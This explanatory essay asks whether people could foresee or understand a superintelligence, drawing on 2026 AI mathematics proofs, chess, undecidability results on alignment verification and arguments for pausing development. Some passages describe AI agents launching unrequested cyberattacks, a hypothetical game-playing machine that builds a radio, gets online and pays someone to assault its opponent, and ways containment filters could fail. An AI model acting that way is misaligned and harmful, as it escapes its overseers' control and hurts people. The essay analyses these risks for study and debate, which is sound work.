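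Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence. A strange intelligence is superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. Even in subjects where it excels, it may make errors that few people would make. For instance, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake shows that a system is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are. They conclude that a machine with extraordinary strengths and some lasting weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything.

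This might leave people with useful work to do, such as checking whatever the machine is bad at. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more likely people are to miss what it is doing. A strange intelligence could be harder to foresee than a very clever person, and it could also fall outside a prohibition. If a law banned only machines that beat the best people in practically every field, as Bostrom's definition would suggest, it would permit a system that designed weapons nobody understood but was very bad at tidying a room.

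### What no mind could do

People can know some of a superintelligence's limits from physics before anyone builds one. Genewein and colleagues call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits it could not escape. No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal would take more than 40 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. These limits are certain but not very informative, because they are so far beyond anything people have built that a machine could stay within all of them and still be incomprehensible.

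The need for experiments is a more serious constraint. Organisms, economies and the weather are too complicated to simulate precisely, so finding out how they respond to something often means trying it and waiting. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. A superintelligence might choose its experiments much better than people do, but it would still have to run them.

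Chaos limits how far ahead even a superintelligence could predict, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.01 degrees and the error doubles every day. After ten days, the error is 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or about 10 degrees, and the forecast is useless. If a superintelligence measured the starting temperature a thousand times more precisely, its forecast would fail after twenty days instead of ten, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. In general, measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast by log₂ k doubling times. To forecast a hundred days ahead, the machine would have to start with an error of about 10⁻²⁹ degrees, and the random motion of atoms would swamp any such measurement.

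Better reasoning cannot recover information that nobody measured, so chaos is a strong reason to doubt that a machine could predict next year's weather. It is a much weaker reason to expect that a superintelligence's inventions will be modest. People build roofs to cope with weather they can't predict, and a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes unpredictable. A superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale, or keep measuring a chaotic system and correct it with small nudges.

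The theory of computation has a similar weakness as a guide to what a superintelligence could do. Genewein and colleagues are confident that no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search a tree of possible games too large for any computer. But chess programs already play superbly without an exhaustive search, so this limit makes almost no practical difference. Many results about hard problems concern exact answers in the worst case, while an approximate answer is often good enough. To rule out a practical ability, people would need to prove that even good approximations are infeasible to compute.

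Such proofs are scarce, though AI has begun to supply some. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports that an internal OpenAI model produced one for the closest vector problem, the task of finding the point in a regular, many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given target. The model proved that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a certain multiple of the shortest distance, a multiple that grows as a power of the number of dimensions. Other supposed limits may disappear. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size.

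They also argue that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get may be to find the approximations and run them. They therefore decline to say whether a superintelligence could cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics. Their chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is less cautious. In a biography quoted by fasterplease, he predicts that people will solve fusion, mine asteroids and extract hydrogen fuel from seawater once they have general AI. People imagined all of these things long ago, so if he is right, AI will achieve astonishing things that people can foresee and understand.

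AI that learns mainly from human writing may face a limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Current models inherit concepts such as force and causality from people, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. If so, their superhuman results would come from speed, memory and new combinations of old ideas, which people could in principle learn. Nobody knows whether the barrier is real. If it is, the proposed way around it is to build systems that form their own concepts from raw sensor data and test them on the world. Doing this would remove one of the better reasons to expect that people could understand the results.

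### Diminishing returns

In July 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that superintelligence is "certainly here" and that surprisingly little has changed. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. But people still drove to work and collected their pay, employment was fairly steady, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Smith suggested that intelligence may have diminishing returns, and that people may already have most of the intelligence that is useful.

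Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing changes little. Smith's own example is Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician. Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes a more testable claim from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit.

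The economic evidence doesn't show much about intelligence. Smith mentions that the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other bottlenecks for the slow effects of AI. If she's right, productivity might grow slowly even if much smarter machines could do much more. It might also grow slowly if returns to intelligence diminish, and the figures would look similar in both cases, at least for the first few years.

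Another objection is that present systems aren't the kind in question. They fall well short of DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. Yampolskiy compares them to a ten-year-old genius, whom nobody would expect to have won a Nobel Prize yet. Deutsch also thinks they are the wrong kind of system, but he doesn't expect them to become the right one. In Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he calls current AI "obedient optimizers" and says that a true general intelligence would be a person. The objection is fair, but it could become an excuse if its supporters never said what kind of system would count. DeepMind's standard at least provides a definition, although testing a system against it directly would be impractical.

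Even if Smith is right, AI could change a great deal. He points out that people can add machine minds by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about research. Improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, because the easier ideas are gone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. Those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, but enough of them could transform technology even if a person could follow the reasoning of any one of them.

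The returns to better reasoning also seem to depend on the subject. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. It works best where the gaps are regular and people can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In biology or politics, a better reasoner soon needs new observations. If machines produce something that people cannot understand, it will probably appear first in mathematics and software, where AI has already made discoveries that people can examine.

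## What existing AI discoveries show about human understanding

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including him, fully understood. He and Claude had found it in just under six weeks. The proof is the hardest test so far of whether people can understand what AI discovers. A computer has checked every step, so nobody can dismiss the parts they don't follow as mistakes.

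### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and about n/log n of the numbers up to n are prime. The hypothesis, if true, would put the tightest possible limit on how far the true count can differ from the best formula of this kind. Formally, it concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. If it is true, every input at which the function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of ½.

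Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude predicted no better than people did, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days when someone asked.

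Alpöge chose the approach. Mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, and one of those proofs uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which he admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

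The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof a day later, after confirming that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but not what it was.

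The length was a poor guide to the difficulty. Many reports repeated Alpöge's statement that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) explains that he was joking and apologised three days later. The code also contained a great deal that the argument didn't need. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of 76,000 lines, which is 99.6% shorter, and a less compressed one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read. Shortening the code doesn't show that people understand what remains, especially as Claude did much of the cutting.

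Meanwhile, people have been working on explanations of the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 265-page guide by 22 November, though one central step rested on 13 statements that the guide did not prove. He has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of the main ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof constructs far more elaborate objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and this conflict eventually yields the exponent ½. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević has also written an article covering the whole proof, using a lot of AI over a few days, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

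The shortest account so far is a six-page note by Olga Holtz of Berkeley, dated 2 December, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) summarises. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She weights the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples can stand in for a continuous average. She proves that if this average stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because even one zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing above the bound. She doesn't prove the hardest part, that the average does stay below the bound, and relies on the Lean proof for it.

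Within twelve days, people could explain why one inequality would settle the question, and they had an outline of how the proof establishes that inequality. But James Maynard of Oxford noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, a cat could never understand a rocket even this well. The proof also seems to rely largely on mathematics that humans developed. Tao thinks it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that connect distant parts of mathematics, and the mathematician Filippo Nuccio remarked that it appears to contain nearly all the number theory of the past fifty years. There are people who know each part of this mathematics, though perhaps no single person knows all of it.

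It is less clear how much of the understanding is human. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his guide, and Holtz used ChatGPT. Two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. Tao divides mathematical work into finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that he thinks AI and Lean speed up only the first two, and that the rest still needs people. People who find a proof themselves learn which steps matter and why other routes fail, but an AI can provide a correct proof without any of that knowledge.

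### Other mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians have had a little longer to study OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros only when their real part is close to 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. But when researchers analyzed it, they found many ideas that people had already toyed with and had perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the papers horribly written, and within a few weeks said he had condensed the argument to half a page. By November there was another proof by a different route. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) credits its author with the idea and an OpenAI model with the first draft, which the author then improved.

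A result from August suggests that some AI discoveries were within human reach for decades. Alpöge and a colleague used Claude to prove that slightly more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, obtained the same kind of bound from two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. Nobody had, so the result was unforeseen in practice, but it was plainly comprehensible to people.

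Unlike these results, which experts had already believed, the AI's result on the unit distance problem contradicted what they believed. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* explains that for decades most mathematicians thought no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model constructed arrangements that do. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model drew on ideas from a distant part of mathematics, and people improved substantially on its result within weeks. They could hardly have done so without understanding it fairly well.

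In July, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture for three or more variables. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take several numbers and produce the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge and Claude found a map in three variables, of degree 7, that meets this condition but sends different inputs to the same output, so no map can undo it.

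The counterexample that AI helped find to the Jacobian conjecture is only 216 characters long, according to Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*, and anyone with algebra software can check it. Checking it does not explain why such a map exists, however. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use some simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they could not explain the coefficients. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at searching through them. If he is right, there may be no deep reason why the counterexample exists.

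To understand this result, Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations, which is not very different from consulting a colleague. Noahpinion mentions this as a sign of how far machines have come, but it does not show that the solution was beyond him.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is better evidence that AI can invent something. A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a pair determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.) It follows that for many practical problems of finding the best arrangement, even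 slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is evidence against the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe, although a new construction is not necessarily a new kind of concept. Her comment also suggests that, within weeks at most, she understood the construction well enough to compare it with earlier work, though that is some way short of a settled account of why it works. Other new objects have been easier to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen lists among OpenAI's summer results a group, in the algebraic sense, with a long-sought property, and calls it simple and easy to describe.

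The number of results may become a bigger obstacle to human understanding than the difficulty of any one of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release and used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution. The release contained 372 families of results. If one mathematician needed a month to digest each family, all of them would take 31 years. Many mathematicians can share that work, but further runs of the model could add more results.

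### Chess and Go

Before 2026, the best-known case of a machine surprising experts was a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016, while beating the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The move, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to commentators until it proved effective. Seven years later, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recalls in El Financiero.

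In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested more directly whether experts can learn from a superhuman machine. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its ideas did not come from human games. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to strategic concepts, and kept only the concepts that they could teach to another network through examples and that were not already common in human play.

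Four grandmasters each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, with no explanation in words, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set. So top players can learn at least some of a superhuman program's concepts from its moves and calculations alone, within a single study.

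The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The selection of concepts matters more, because the researchers would have discarded any ideas that nobody can teach from examples before a grandmaster saw them. The study is good evidence that the gap between AlphaZero and the best players can be partly bridged, but it can't show how much of the gap consists of such unteachable ideas.

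### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design the parts of radio chips that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers normally start from familiar, regular shapes and adjust them. The group instead divides a small area into a grid of squares, each with or without metal. A neural network predicts how any pattern of metal squares will affect a signal, much faster than a full simulation would, and a search program uses these predictions to look for a pattern that affects the signal in the required way. The group reported in *Nature Communications* (2024) that this takes minutes. Skilled engineers can need weeks for the same work.

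The resulting patterns look random, more like a damaged barcode than a circuit. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, though they can work better than conventional designs. He is describing a narrower problem than that of the cat and the rocket. Physicists have known the equations that govern these chips since the nineteenth century. Engineers can simulate a pattern, build it and measure what it does, and they still need to catch the designs that don't work. But they don't have a short explanation of why this particular arrangement of squares works, and there may not be one if the behaviour depends on hundreds of small contributions. Yampolskiy's argument about long explanations seems to apply here, but the lack of a short one does little harm because the engineers know what they asked for and can test whether they got it.

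The gravitational-wave detectors are a better example of people catching up. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and detectors such as LIGO in the United States find them by sending laser light along arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program to search through possible arrangements of mirrors, lasers and other components. In simulations, its best designs outperformed the best human designs under realistic constraints. Some could observe up to 50 times the volume of space, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Nobody has built one of these detectors, so the gains are predictions, although they come from well-tested physics.

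Rana Adhikari, who has worked on LIGO for decades, told the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy in 2025 that the AI's early detector designs were a mess and looked alien. One sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it left the detector. Adhikari's team needed months to work out why this helped. The ring reduced quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had described in theory decades earlier, but nobody had pursued the idea for such a detector. Adhikari said he would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. Experts did not foresee the design, even though the principle behind it was already in their literature.

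### Concepts that people may be unable to express

In all these cases people look at what an AI produces, and they might understand the result but still miss something about how the AI represents the world. That would be a failure to understand the AI, rather than just a failure to foresee what it does. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use "xeno-representations", which are distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

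Researchers can already find some human concepts inside models. One team found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests, and when they removed it, the model refused much less often. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers could also locate a pattern, measure when it occurs, alter it and record how the model's behaviour changes without being able to say what the pattern means. But most current methods begin with a concept that a person has chosen, such as deception or sentiment, so they are good at finding what models and people share and could easily miss anything else.

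The paper also includes a formal argument that more properties exist than people could ever describe. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could go in a single infinite list. Suppose a model had infinitely many possible internal states. A property corresponds to a set of those states, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every set. Some properties would therefore have no description in any human language.

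This argument has much the same weakness as Yampolskiy's argument from data compression. It proves that indescribable properties exist in an idealised space, but not that any model uses one. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. Any property it computes has a finite description, namely the network's weights and the procedure for running them. That description might be useless to a person, but the problem would again be its length. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question. They propose a way to investigate it, but do not claim to have found any.

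One existing technique that might help translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from the text alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the text preserved. A persistent loss could mean that the model has concepts that language can't capture, but it could also mean that the translation is inaccurate or the text too short. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could allow longer descriptions or teach people new terms, and see whether the loss shrinks. Russian speakers have separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the distinction without much trouble. A missing word is therefore much weaker evidence of a limit on human understanding than a distinction that people still can't grasp after a serious attempt to teach it.

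### How far the evidence reaches

The table lists the cases by whether experts foresaw them and whether people understood them later.

| Case | Foreseen? | Understood later? |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Truth expected; date and method not | Outline within two weeks; nobody yet understands the whole |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Truth expected; proof not expected for decades | Largely, within weeks |
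| Two-thirds of the zeros (2026) | No | Yes; new proof from older papers within about three months |
| Unit distance problem (2026) | No; experts believed the opposite | Yes, within weeks |
| Jacobian conjecture (2026) | No; people spent decades trying to prove it | Checkable at once; only partly explained |
| Unique Games Conjecture (2026) | Conjectured; the construction was new | In part; an expert could identify what was new within weeks |
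| AlphaGo's move 37 (2016) | No | Yes, soon afterwards |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts (2023) | Not common in human play | In part, during one study |
| Radio chips (2024) | Shapes not foreseen | Behaviour measurable; no short explanation |
| Gravitational-wave detectors (2025) | No | One design, after months |

Almost all of these discoveries surprised experts, but none is a clear example of something people could never understand. This fits Deutsch's view better than it fits the cat analogy. The fit is imperfect because Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand eventually, which a few weeks or years can't test.

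These systems may also be a poor guide to a superintelligence that surpasses people by a much wider margin. Nearly all the problems they worked on came from people, who already had the concepts needed to state them. For example, nobody could have asked an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis before people had defined the zeta function. A superintelligence might choose its own problems, and some of them might need concepts that people lack. Most of the systems also learned from human mathematics and writing, so it isn't surprising that experts recognise the ideas in their results. AlphaZero did not learn from records of human games, but it still played chess by human rules on a board of 64 squares.

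People have also known enough to work with these systems and understand their results. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, and Adhikari recognised an old theory in a strange design. If a system were much further ahead of people, perhaps nobody would know where to start. It might also be a far better teacher, and could perhaps lead people through ideas they would never manage alone. But people who couldn't judge its explanations would have to trust it, and its skill at explaining wouldn't guarantee that it was honest.

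Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, software that catches false steps even if nobody understands the proof. Biology, medicine and politics have nothing comparable. Doctors use some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. But a trial can detect only effects that somebody thought to measure and that appear before it ends.

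## What can be predicted about a smarter mind, and what that implies for stopping

People who can't foresee what a smarter opponent will do can often still foresee who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, explains this in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move, but he expects the former world chess champion to beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can be confident that they will get there.

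*Vingean uncertainty*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry named after Vernor Vinge, uses a thought experiment to show that this confidence is more than a vague respect for clever people. Suppose someone is playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, and assigns a probability to each move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something the player missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

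Chess ratings put numbers on such forecasts. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can therefore expect to score about nine points in the first case and one in the second, without being able to name the stronger player's next move in any of them.

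The formula is roughly right in practice. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked the official version of the curve against 1.54 million games. Players with a lead of exactly 400 points scored 88.2%, and those with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98% and 100%. Sonas found that the curve fits well if every lead is reduced by a sixth. A 400-point lead then becomes 333 points, for which the formula gives 87%.

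### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov is trying to win, and the rules of chess define winning. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do. Developers can't reliably set the goals of the models they train, as the unrequested cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents showed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. This is plausible, but we would still need to know those goals to predict the outcome.

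Chess is also a contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But the passenger benefits when the friend driving to the airport knows the city far better. Whether people and a superintelligence would be opponents depends on its goals, so anyone unsure about its goals should also be unsure whether they would be opponents.

Finally, chess ratings measure the gap between two players using their past games. No superintelligence has a record against people, and we can't tell from the definition how often one would get its way in a conflict. The size of the gap matters because a 50-point lead in chess gives an expected score of only 0.57, so predicting the winner is little better than guessing.

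Chess ratings also apply only when both sides start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points. It predicts that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and that a grandmaster rated 2500 would easily beat it.

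Nobody seems to have tried this with AlphaZero, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a test of a similar program with a milder handicap. Leela played without its queen, and its human opponents played without one knight. Each side had three minutes for the game plus a second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 such games, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. If a knight is worth three pawns, the forum post's arithmetic would have put Leela's rating at about 2100, but it performed at about 2600.

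The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the challenge, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute of thinking time, so a head start and time to think can make up for a large gap in skill. But experts still mostly lost when they began with what Kaufman calls a "resignable position" for the machine. In any conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the world's factories, power stations and weapons, but nobody knows how large a gap in skill that advantage could make up for.

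Some predictions about a smarter mind don't require knowing its goal. The Arbital entry gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could tell that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. The forum post similarly predicts that a superintelligence would need to get energy from sources such as sunlight, fuel or the Earth's heat, and move it to where it was needed, to affect the world on a large scale. People use the same energy, so there is some reason to expect competition whatever the superintelligence's goals are. The need for energy alone isn't enough to predict how that competition would end.

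### What no test can settle for every program

Some computer scientists think that mathematics rules out a general safety test for AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose someone has written a verifier, a program that reads the code of any other program and correctly reports whether it will ever misbehave. An opponent could write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves perfectly if the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

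*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same result from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T in isolation and harms people if and only if T finishes. A reliable test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

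Rice's theorem extends this kind of result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Computer scientists call such properties undecidable. The theorem's reach is disputed. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether traits like being moral or contained are undecidable, so it may be logically possible to test for some of them.

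Even where these proofs apply, they show only that no single procedure gives the right answer for every possible program. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and this is easy for a program that prints the date and stops. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is pessimistic about containing AI but accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

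An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows that particular cases can be settled even when no general procedure exists. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were still about 40 five-state programs that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved which five-state programs stop and which run forever, and a computer checked the proof.

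Undecidability is also not specific to superintelligence. The same proofs apply to phone apps, which billions of people use without any formal guarantee of safety. Undecidability alone is therefore not enough reason to avoid building something.

Melo and colleagues suggest designing AI so that its safety can be proved. Developers would start with components already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which still allows infinitely many programs. One such design adds a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with something harmless. The main difficulty is defining "bad" precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition. The guarantee may also fail if the system works as an agent, because the filter checks one output at a time, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to harm.

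A proof may also exist but take far too long to find. If a network accepts inputs of L bits, someone could in theory test all 2ᴸ of them. For an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, that means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification has succeeded only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is a better reason for pessimism than the theorem, though it is an engineering judgement and could be wrong.

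Recursive self-improvement makes the problem harder because the program keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, allows that someone might certify a fixed system at one moment. But no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safe one will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. This seems too strong for particular systems. A program that switched daily between two harmless behaviours would never stop changing, but it would be easy to prove that it stays harmless. Developers could also let a system make only changes it can prove safe, though it would then have to give up every improvement without such a proof, which might be most of them.

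### From not knowing to not building

The argument for halting is that people can build safeguards only against dangers they can imagine, and a superintelligence would find options they can't imagine. Some of the resulting mistakes couldn't be undone, so people couldn't learn from a failure and try again, as engineers usually do. On this view, people have to decide before the system exists, and they should not build it until they know it would be safe.

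Tam Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes a version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt thinks AI will become harder to understand, no safety measure will be certain to work, and a superintelligence, which might emerge almost overnight, would find any remaining flaw. Hunt therefore wants a worldwide pause in frontier AI development, and thinks safety research does harm by encouraging developers to continue.

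Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives an example of how a safeguard might fail. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. An inspector reading a superintelligence's plans might approve a dangerous one for the same reason. The air conditioner is unforeseeable but not incomprehensible, since a teacher could explain it. But an explanation wouldn't help an inspector who had to decide on a plan before understanding it.

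But people can sometimes guard against things they haven't imagined. Taking away Leela's queen weakens all of its plans, including the ones that no human player would think of. Limiting an AI's chips or cutting it off from the internet might work the same way. However, such limits would have to hold in the real world, which has no fixed rules about what counts as a move. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that plays noughts and crosses, a game in which any careful person can force a draw. It turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Strict isolation would prevent some of this but also make the machine much less useful.

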